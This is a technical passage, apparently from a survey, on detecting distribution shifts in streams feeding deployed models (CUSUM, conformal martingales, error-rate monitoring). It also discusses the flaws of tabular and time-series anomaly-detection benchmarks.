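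Research on streams therefore uses two other measures. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the average run length as the average number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of readings between a change and the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both. In one of the paper's examples, the average reading rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, which is too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 readings after the change, but lowering the threshold to 1 caused a false alarm at reading 112.

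The delay also depends on the monitor's readings just before the change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes two conventions for measuring the delay, one that assumes the least favourable earlier readings and one that averages over the possible earlier readings.

### Comparing a recent batch with reference data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one column at a time. For several channels, or for embeddings, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

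1. Keep a reference set of familiar readings and a window of the most recent ones.
2. Choose a similarity function k that equals 1 for identical readings and approaches 0 as they get further apart.
3. Compute MMD² = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the window) − 2 × (average k between the two).
4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to shuffle the reference and recent readings together many times and see how large the result gets by chance.

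One test compares how similar readings are across two sets with how similar they are within each set. If both sets come from the same distribution, the two similarities are about equal and the result is close to zero. Another test links each reading to its nearest neighbours and counts how many links cross a possible time of change. Few crossings suggest that the earlier and later readings differ.

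Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, point out that these tests depend heavily on window size. A small window gives noisy results, while a large one delays detection because old readings dilute the new ones. The nearest-neighbour test also needs an initial period of clean readings, so it can't detect a change during that period.

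When readings are correlated over time, a monitor can raise many more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow. Suppose a monitor checks the average of the last 100 readings, and each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 0.81 with the one before that, and so on. The 100 readings then contain about as much information about the average as six independent ones. A threshold that would give a 1% false alarm rate per window if the readings were independent gives about 29% instead. Setting the threshold on shuffled readings doesn't help, because shuffling removes the correlation that causes the extra false alarms. The monitor could use readings that are further apart, but it would then take longer to fill a window.

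### Adding up small deviations

A batch test forgets everything that happened before its window. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small deviations instead. To detect a rise in the average, it uses

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest reading, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under normal conditions. The slack k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. Subtracting k pulls the total towards zero until a large enough change makes it rise on average. The maximum keeps the total from falling far below zero during a long quiet period, which would delay a later alarm.

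In this invented example, k is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 5, and the change happens at reading 5.

| Reading | z | z − k | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes at reading 10. By then, no single reading has reached 2.33, the level that 1% of ordinary readings exceed, so a monitor that compared each reading separately with that level would not yet have detected the change.

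If ordinary readings are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 930 readings, or every 16 minutes for the pump. Raising the threshold to 9.5 reduces this to about one a day, while the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation increases only from about 10 readings to about 19. A monitor that checked each reading separately would need a threshold of 4.2 to have one false alarm a day, and would take 27 minutes on average to detect the same shift.

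This favourable exchange follows from a general result that Xie and colleagues present for CUSUM when false alarms are rare:

detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distributions before and after the change differ. It is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.005 for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, so the smaller shift takes about 100 times as long to detect.

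CUSUM is much less useful for brief events. A single extreme reading of 5 would add only 4.5 to the total, not enough to raise an alarm in the example. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, also recommends CUSUM for sustained changes rather than isolated anomalies.

The full version of CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, so the engineer has to know the distributions before and after the change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) argues that these distributions are usually unknown in practice. Dependence between readings also causes trouble, because a run of high readings raises the total even if nothing has changed. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020), which uses call-centre data, explains that CUSUM can remain optimal for some dependent data, but only if the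 model describes the dependence correctly.

### Betting that something has changed

A conformal p-value avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The monitor scores the new reading and n familiar calibration readings, for example by their distance from the training data, and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new reading's score, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. When the new reading and the calibration readings are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the chance of a p-value of 0.04 or lower is at most 4%.

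That guarantee applies to each reading separately, so a threshold of 1% still allows 864 false alarms a day. Lowering the threshold requires more calibration data, because p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To limit the pump's monitor to one false alarm a day, the engineer would need at least 86,399 calibration readings.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends conformal p-values for finding unusual observations and conformal martingales for deciding whether a stream has changed. A martingale starts at 1, and in the simplest version the monitor multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each reading, where p is that reading's p-value. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1 and the martingale isn't expected to grow. A series of low p-values makes it grow.

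By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a threshold of 100, for which the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the stream runs.

These are approximate p-values for the readings in the CUSUM example:

| Reading | p | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
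| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.38 | 6.41 |

When CUSUM raises its alarm, the martingale's wealth is 6.4. At the same pace, it would take eight or nine more readings to reach 100. The martingale is slower partly because its guarantee is much stronger than one false alarm every 930 readings.

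It also reacts more slowly the longer it runs. On ordinary data, the wealth in this simple version typically shrinks by about 4% per reading, so after 100 readings it is around 0.01 and has to grow 10,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues deal with this by dividing the current wealth by its lowest earlier value, as CUSUM does with its total. This gives a weaker guarantee. With a threshold of c, the average time to a false alarm is at least c readings.

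In one experiment, a model predicted the quality of white wines until the stream switched to red wines. With a random forest and a threshold of 100, the median delay was 70 wines when the score was the signed prediction error and 222 when it was the absolute error. The median delay was 29 wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training wine, which doesn't use labels. However, a distance score also reacts to new inputs that the model still predicts well, as happened with patients from another hospital.

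*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid such needless alarms. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, and a hospital begins to admit more young adults, whose risk is easy to predict. The method gives young adults in the calibration data more weight, so the new patients no longer look unusual as a group. If the patients are too different for reweighting, or if the relationship between symptoms and sepsis changes, the wealth still grows.

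On three tables where the relationship between inputs and answers changed, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 rows on average to raise an alarm. A method that directly tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true value took 537 to 803 rows. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The ordinary martingale was just as fast as the weighted one, so the weighting mainly reduces needless alarms. When Prinster and colleagues instead required an average of 20,000 rows between false alarms, the lead over direct tracking was much smaller and disappeared on one table. All these methods need the true answer for every row.

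Dependence in time is a more basic problem for martingales than for CUSUM, because a martingale tests whether the readings are exchangeable, and most time series are not. A warm afternoon could produce an hour of low p-values and set off an alarm that correctly detects non-exchangeable readings but is useless. The weighted version has a similar limit. Prinster and colleagues corrected their proof by adding the condition that, once the values of past observations are known, their order must not help predict the next one. A temperature series fails this condition because the latest reading predicts the next one better than a reading from last week does.

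### Testing whole windows

CODiT, by Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, computes conformal p-values for whole windows, so it can detect an unusual order of ordinary readings. It works like the image detectors that recognise rotations:

1. Train a network on familiar windows to recognise which of several changes an engineer has made, such as reversing the window, shuffling it or doubling its speed.
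2. Make a random change to the new window. The network's error in recognising it is the score.
3. Compare the score with those of calibration windows to get a p-value. Use only one window from each calibration recording, because windows from the same recording are not independent.
4. Repeat this n times and combine the p-values using Fisher's method. For two p-values with product t, the combined value is t(1 − ln t).

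Two p-values of 0.1, for example, give 0.01 × (1 + 4.6) = 0.056. Neither is remarkable alone, but together they are fairly unusual.

On recordings of people walking, CODiT separated patients with three neurological diseases from healthy people with an AUROC of 84%, compared with 76% for a one-class support vector machine. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, it did worse than the simpler method on the shortest windows (69% against 78%). The test included only five healthy people.

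Kaur and colleagues also measured detection delay on simulated driving videos. When day gradually turned to night, CODiT raised its first alert after 1.4 windows on average, while a detector that tracks movement between video frames took 85 windows. At the thresholds used, both detectors flagged about 5% of ordinary windows. Random alerts at that rate would take about 20 windows on average to produce the first alert, so the second detector was slower than chance.

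The false alarm guarantee covers only one window. To extend it to a sequence, the monitor would need new calibration windows for every test, which Kaur and colleagues consider too slow. Even for one window, the proof seems to have a gap. Fisher's method requires independent p-values, but all n concern the same window, and an odd but healthy walking pattern could make many of them low at once. In a check on driving videos, the average false alarm rate matched the target. However, that check used overlapping calibration windows, contrary to step 3, and combined only five p-values, while the walking test combined 100.

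### Monitoring a forecaster by its errors

A monitor that uses forecast errors can't check a forecast until the predicted value arrives, which takes an hour for an hour-ahead forecast. It therefore can't warn about the first bad forecast ahead of time. But it measures the model's actual mistakes, without anyone having to label them.

Forecast errors are also easier to monitor than raw readings. In *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025) explain that a good forecaster accounts for trends, seasons and dependence, so its errors should be nearly independent. They run CUSUM on the errors to detect bias and on the squared errors to detect a change in variability. Monitoring the readings directly would mean fitting a new model after each possible change, which takes at least one full season of new data if the readings are seasonal.

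The drawback is that some forecasters partly adapt to a change. Suppose a forecaster expects each reading to be 90% as far from the usual average as the previous one. If the readings jump by 10 and stay there, its error is 10 at first and only 1 after that. Grundy and colleagues see no need for an alarm if the forecaster adapts completely, because its forecasts are still accurate. A pump operator may still want one, because the jump could mean the pump is faulty.

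The same approach works for more complex models. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies CUSUM to the errors of a model that predicts where vehicles will go. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos apply it to the errors of any model trained on normal data, using

φₜ = (eₜ − μ)² − σ²

Here eₜ is the latest error, limited to the range −C to C, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of normal errors. Larger or more variable errors raise the average of φ above zero. The method can miss a change that makes the data easier to predict, such as when a broken sensor keeps repeating the same value.

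For independent errors, a certain threshold provably guarantees the chosen average time between false alarms, but it can make detection slow. With σ = 1, C = 3 and a target shift of one standard deviation, one false alarm a day requires a threshold of about 3,700. After such a shift, the total rises by about 0.5 per second, so the alarm takes about two hours, whereas CUSUM with known normal distributions took about 19 seconds.

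An engineer can instead set the threshold by simulation. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a warning system for drought and heavy rain that resamples segments of data containing no change and adjusts the threshold until the average time to a false alarm matches the target. Resampling whole segments preserves some of the dependence between readings, but the threshold is reliable only if future normal data resemble those segments.

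### Adapting the p-values to the forecaster

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, combine conformal p-values with pretrained forecasters such as Chronos, without retraining them:

1. At each step, the forecaster uses the last 52 readings to predict the next 15.
2. When a reading arrives, the monitor collects the 15 forecasts made for it earlier and calculates their errors.
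3. It compares each error with past errors of forecasts made equally far ahead. Each past error has a weight between 0 and 1, and the p-value is (1 + total weight of past errors at least as large) / (1 + total weight of all past errors).
4. It raises an alarm if the median of the 15 p-values is below a threshold.
5. After every ten readings, it adjusts the weights to spread recent p-values more evenly between 0 and 1.

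For instance, the weights can favour errors from the same point in a repeating cycle. If the errors are not exchangeable, the false alarm rate for one reading can exceed the chosen rate α, but only by a limited amount, which depends on how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if the new error swapped places with a past one. An operator usually can't calculate that amount, so the displayed p-value is only approximately a false alarm rate.

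The table shows averages over seven collections of single-channel time series, all forecast by Chronos. Calibration error is the gap between the stated and actual false alarm rates. The researchers chose each threshold in hindsight to give the best detection score.

| Method | Normal readings flagged | Calibration error | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive p-values | 7.7% | 0.025 | 0.355 |
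| Fixed conformal p-values | 11.1% | 0.038 | 0.310 |
| Normal distribution fitted to errors | 12.3% | 0.075 | 0.265 |

The adaptive method was better on all three measures, but flagging 7.7% of readings would give the pump operator more than 6,600 false alarms a day. Martinez Gil and colleagues also found that the method quickly adapts to an anomalous period and stops raising alarms. They consider this useful because it spares the operator repeated alarms about one event. But if a coolant leak continues, an operator who misses the early alarms may not get any more.

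### Tracking the error rate with few labels

A forecast can be checked against the actual value when it arrives, but to find a classifier's errors, someone has to label a sample of its outputs. Checking a few outputs a day gives a very noisy estimate of the error rate. A language model can grade many more, but its grades may be biased.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a paper from February, use the human labels to correct the automatic ones:

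estimated error rate = η G_unlabelled + (T_labelled − η G_labelled)

G is the error rate according to the automatic grader and T is the true error rate. Suppose η is 1 and the grader finds errors in 20% of the unlabelled answers. On the labelled answers, it finds errors in 18%, but people find them in 24%. The estimated error rate is then 20% + (24% − 18%) = 26%. The correction removes the grader's bias on average for any η that doesn't depend on the current data. The method lowers η when the grader's past verdicts were poor predictors of the true ones.

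The monitor averages these estimates made since deployment and calculates a lower bound that allows for chance. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. In most of the experiments that limit was 25%, which is high for a system in use.

In one test, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba, answered questions from public exams and quizzes. At each step the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions. The researchers added harder questions from step 200, and the average error rate rose above the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, after the model had answered about 3,500 more questions. A method that used only the labelled questions raised its alarm at step 530.

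Compared with fixing η at 1, adjusting it reduced the average time to an alarm from 528 to 509 steps with a small grader of 3 billion parameters, and from 461 to 450 steps with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Averaging since deployment also makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm the longer it runs. Suppose the error rate jumps from 20% to 50% and the monitor tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points in the average. If the jump comes after 200 steps, the average crosses the 25% limit 40 steps later, but after 2,000 steps it takes 400. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they want to detect lasting deterioration rather than brief lapses. An operator who needs faster alarms could restart the average regularly, but would then have to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

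The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the grader, but it requires the labelled questions to be a random sample of those arriving at the time. If people label only the answers that users complain about, the estimate will be too high. Labels must also arrive promptly, which is realistic for quiz answers but not for loans.

### Language-model traffic as a stream

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Yao Xie, June 2026) proposes treating all use of a language model as a stream with possible change points. The operator scores each completed interaction, which consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a software tool, and runs a change detector on the scores. The score could be, for example, whether the user corrected the answer or whether the model refused.

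A monitor watching a stream could catch problems unrelated to unusual prompts, such as a model update that might make refusals more common or a change to the document search that might make answers less reliable. An alarm could lead the operator to audit a sample of answers, switch to a fallback or suspend one feature. Xie adds that confidence levels calibrated before such a change may no longer be valid, so the operator may have to recalibrate them.

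Interactions are not exchangeable, because users adapt their next prompt to the last answer. One frustrated user who corrects the model ten times in a row could look like a change in the model. Scoring each conversation once would reduce this problem, but the monitor would have to wait for conversations to end, and several conversations might still come from the same user. Xie's proposal contains no experiments, and Zhang and colleagues tested on separate exam questions rather than conversations, so neither shows how much this dependence would increase false alarms.

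## Can anomaly-detection benchmarks stand in for tests of monitors?

Few benchmarks test monitors on tabular or time-series data, but there are large ones for anomaly detection. These measure how well a detector finds rare or abnormal data points. They usually include no deployed model, so a high score doesn't show that a detector's alerts would coincide with a model's errors.

### An anomaly is not an error

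Suppose a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay. A surgeon who earns £900,000 asks to borrow £2,000. The application is an obvious anomaly, but the model correctly predicts repayment. A teacher with average income and debts also applies. The model predicts repayment again, but the teacher defaults. A perfect anomaly detector would flag the surgeon's application and miss the teacher's, which is the one the model got wrong.

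These invented figures show how much this can matter over 10,000 applications.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 70 | 30 |
| Normal applications | 8,910 | 990 |

The perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 but catches only 30 of the 1,020 errors, about 3%. Its alerts are still somewhat useful, because 30% of the applications it flags involve errors, compared with 10% of applications chosen at random.

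The formal definitions of anomaly detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection also differ. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) defines both as deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution, but OOD detection also requires the system to assign every accepted input to one of a list of known classes.

### Thousands of tables

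The usual benchmark for tables is *ADBench*, in which Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. They took 47 datasets from earlier collections and made ten from images and text, using embeddings from pretrained networks as the columns. In these ten, one class counts as normal, and a sample of the others, making up 5% of the data, counts as anomalous.

None of the 14 algorithms that learn without labels was statistically better than the rest, and the best choice depended on the kind of anomaly. Among artificial anomalies, nearest-neighbour distance did best on those far from all normal data, and the local outlier factor did best on those that were unusual only compared with their neighbours. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods designed for partly labelled data beat the best algorithm that used no labels.

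Han and colleagues split each dataset at random and kept the share of anomalies equal in the training and test data. A test of a monitor that detects new classes instead needs a class that is missing from the training data.

A very simple rule also does well on ADBench. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) scored each row by the share of its columns with a value in the lowest or highest 5% of the training data. This rule ranked second of five methods, ahead of two based on neural networks, although the differences were not statistically significant. The rule can't detect an anomaly whose values are each ordinary on their own, such as a point in the middle of a ring of normal points. It would also miss the 19-year-old applicant with 25 years of work experience.

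Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MACRODATA* that anomalies in ADBench mostly resemble random noise added to every column, so simple distance measures are enough to find them. One of the best-performing newer methods, DTE-NP, comes from the theory of diffusion models, but Ding and colleagues show that it ranks rows exactly by their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours.

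Their own collection, MacrOData, appeared in February 2026 and has 2,446 datasets in three parts.

| Part | Datasets | Source of the anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| OddBench | 790 | Rows that a real table labels as, for example, "fraud", "failure" or "defect" |
| OvRBench | 856 | All classes except the largest, usually thinned out |
| SynBench | 800 | Artificial rows, for example with a broken relationship between columns |

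Relabelled classes supply the anomalies in 35% of all the datasets and 52% of the real ones. They also do so in at least the ten new datasets in ADBench. A smaller class isn't necessarily abnormal, so this is a questionable test of anomaly detection. It is closer to a test of a monitor, because a class missing from the training data is a semantic shift, and Ding and colleagues defend the practice partly for this reason. But when there is only one normal class, there is no classifier to monitor.

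To build OddBench, Ding and colleagues searched a collection of 627 million tables, inspected 2,907 candidates by hand and kept 790. They removed rows with missing values and categorical columns, two things that make hospital records hard to monitor. They also removed tables in which a supervised model separated anomalies from normal rows with an AUROC below 60%. This gets rid of meaningless labels, but the errors a monitor has to catch may also be hard to tell from the cases the model gets right.

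The table shows average ranks among 14 methods over all 2,446 datasets, where lower is better.

| Method | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Foundation model for outlier detection | 4.84 |
| EGMM | Ensemble that describes the data as mixtures of normal distributions | 4.88 |
| TabPFN-OD | TabPFN, adapted to predict each column from the others | 5.22 |
| Local outlier factor | Classical | 6.20 |
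| Nearest neighbour | Classical | 6.68 |
| Isolation forest | Classical | 9.56 |
| NPT-AD | Neural network trained on each table | 11.44 |

OutFormer's lead over EGMM is small but statistically significant, and it is much faster. OutFormer comes from the same research group as the benchmark. The foundation models need no tuning, while the other methods' scores are averages over several settings. Averaging seems fair, because an engineer without labelled anomalies can't tell which setting is best.

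MacrOData is large enough that it can reveal differences that 57 datasets could not, but its ranking of detectors may not hold for monitoring. The isolation forest came 12th of 14 on MacrOData. On NEO-Tab, the benchmark with new customers and unknown classes, switching to new customers reduced its performance much less than that of several stronger detectors. MacrOData can't measure this effect because it assigns normal rows to training and test data at random.

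### Time series that one line of code can solve

Time-series benchmarks have had more basic problems. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular collections from Yahoo, NASA and others. They could find the anomalies in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series with one line of code. In more than half of the 367, the line only had to check whether the change between consecutive readings exceeded a fixed number.

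Wu and Keogh chose that number separately for each series, knowing where the anomalies were, so their result doesn't show that the rule would work on new data. It still means that success on these series is weak evidence for a complicated detector.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. A series of New York taxi journeys has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh identified at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found only those seven would score zero. In some other series, anomalies make up more than half of the test data. Anomalies also occur near the end of series so often that a rule that always flags the last reading has a good chance of being right.

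Wu and Keogh published a replacement, the UCR archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) objects that real series usually contain several anomalies, and that some UCR series have suspicious stretches that aren't labeled. It also argues for keeping some easy anomalies, because sophisticated detectors sometimes miss them.

### How random alarms can score 0.92

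Many papers made their results look better with a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one reading in an anomalous interval, the rule counts every reading in that interval as detected. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough for an operator to investigate and find the whole anomaly.

Suppose a pump's record has 10,000 readings, including five anomalous intervals of 200 readings each. Detector A flags 2% of readings at random. Detector B flags all of three intervals, misses the other two and raises no false alarms. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged readings that are anomalous, and recall R, the share of anomalous readings flagged:

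F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Detector | Anomalous readings flagged | Normal readings flagged | F1 | F1 after point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (random) | 20 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| B | 600 of 1,000 | 0 of 9,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of flagging at least one reading in a given interval. If it does so in all five, point adjustment raises its correct flags from 20 to 1,000 but leaves its false alarms at 180. Its precision becomes 1,000/1,180, or 85%, and its recall becomes 100%. A now scores higher than B, even though A's alarms contain no information about the pump.

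*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) suggests calculating precision before the adjustment. A's precision is then 20/200, or 10%, and its F1 falls to 0.18. Another version of the adjustment applies to an interval only if the detector flags a minimum share of it. With a minimum of 20%, A would need 40 hits in an interval but gets about four, so its F1 stays at 0.03.

Real benchmarks show the same problem. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) warns that point adjustment can produce misleading rankings. It also reports that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment.

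The newer measures also have a weakness. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested how often random scores came within 10% of the best of six real detectors on the UCR archive. Under VUS-ROC, a version of AUROC that gives credit for near misses, one random attempt did so on 4% of series, and the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. Under VUS-PR, which uses the precision–recall curve instead, the share rose only from 2% to 8%. A researcher who runs a detector many times and reports the best run can therefore get a flattering VUS-ROC result without obviously cheating.

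### Do complex detectors win on better data?

Liu and Paparrizos built TSB-AD to correct these flaws. It has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, with separate series for tuning, and uses VUS-PR as its main measure. They used it to compare 25 statistical methods, 10 neural networks and 5 foundation models.

Sub-PCA ranked first on series with one channel. It finds the main patterns in short windows and flags windows that don't fit them. More than half of the top 12 methods on these series were statistical. On series with several channels, the top three were two neural networks and ordinary PCA, the statistical method behind Sub-PCA. Simple networks generally did better than elaborate transformers.

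Foundation models were good at finding single anomalous readings, and two forecasters, TimesFM and Chronos, ranked first and third on that task. Foundation models did worse on long anomalies. During a long anomaly, a forecaster that predicts one reading at a time soon has mostly anomalous readings as input, so its forecasts may start to fit the anomaly.

These results support trying a simple detector first, but not using the same one everywhere. In *TSB-AutoAD* (2025), Liu, Lee and Paparrizos note that a detector that works well on one dataset may fail on another. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), a benchmark, draws the same conclusion from four surveys.

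TSB-AD may also make anomalies look easier to find than they are. To get single-channel series from some of the larger recordings, Liu and Paparrizos ran existing detectors on every channel and kept the channels where the detectors did best. This favours channels with reliable labels, but it leaves out anomalies that no current detector can find.

### How useful are these collections for monitoring?

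An anomaly benchmark is a reasonable first test for some monitors. An input monitor that looks for broken sensors or wrong units has nearly the same task as an anomaly detector. Benchmark collections also provide working code for dozens of baselines, so a researcher can quickly check whether a new detector beats a simple rule.

Röchner and colleagues think that averaging over many different datasets hides what matters in each application. They want separate benchmarks for groups of applications with the same requirements, such as real-time processing or few false alarms. They acknowledge the objection that this could split the field into many small benchmarks whose results nobody can compare.

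Even a benchmark for real-time anomaly detection would lack a model to monitor. And current time-series tests often give the detector information that a monitor wouldn't have. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), which follows the TSB-AD protocol, rescales each series by its overall average and spread, which a monitor can't calculate before all the readings have arrived. TSB-AD also leaves out the choice of threshold, so its main results don't show how many false alarms an operator would get.

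### Turning a benchmark into a test of a monitor

Many of the tables behind OvRBench began as classification datasets, so researchers could restore their original classes and build a test as follows:

1. Choose a table with at least three classes and a column that identifies the customer or the date. Leave out one class and train a model on the others.
2. Test it on the missing class and on known classes from new customers or later dates. Mix in the missing class at a realistic rate.
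3. Record whether the model is right about each row. Every prediction for the missing class is an error.
4. Set the monitor's threshold on familiar rows before the test begins.
5. Count the errors caught and the correct predictions rejected, and give each a cost.

NEO-Tab already covers most of the first two steps, but it has only 14 tables and doesn't account for the model's errors on known classes. A larger version would probably still be much smaller than MacrOData, because many tables don't record which customer or period a row belongs to.

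The costs can change which monitor is best. In the loan example, suppose that checking an application costs £20 and always reveals an error, and that each error caught saves £500. The perfect anomaly detector raises 100 alerts and catches 30 errors, so it saves £13,000 after the cost of the checks. A less precise monitor that raises 1,000 alerts and catches 200 errors saves £80,000. If a check costs between about £95 and £150, the anomaly detector saves more. Above £150, both monitors lose money.

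For time series, TS-OOD already includes a classifier, but its unknown classes come from the same sensors as the known ones. TSB-AD could provide a different test without new labels. It uses Chronos's forecast error as an anomaly score, but researchers could instead treat Chronos as the deployed model and its large errors as the events to predict. At each step, a monitor would see only the readings so far and have to warn of a bad forecast before the actual value arrived. The test would count the bad forecasts the monitor caught and its false alarms per day. Doubtful labels, such as those for the New York taxi journeys, would not matter, because later readings show how wrong each forecast was.
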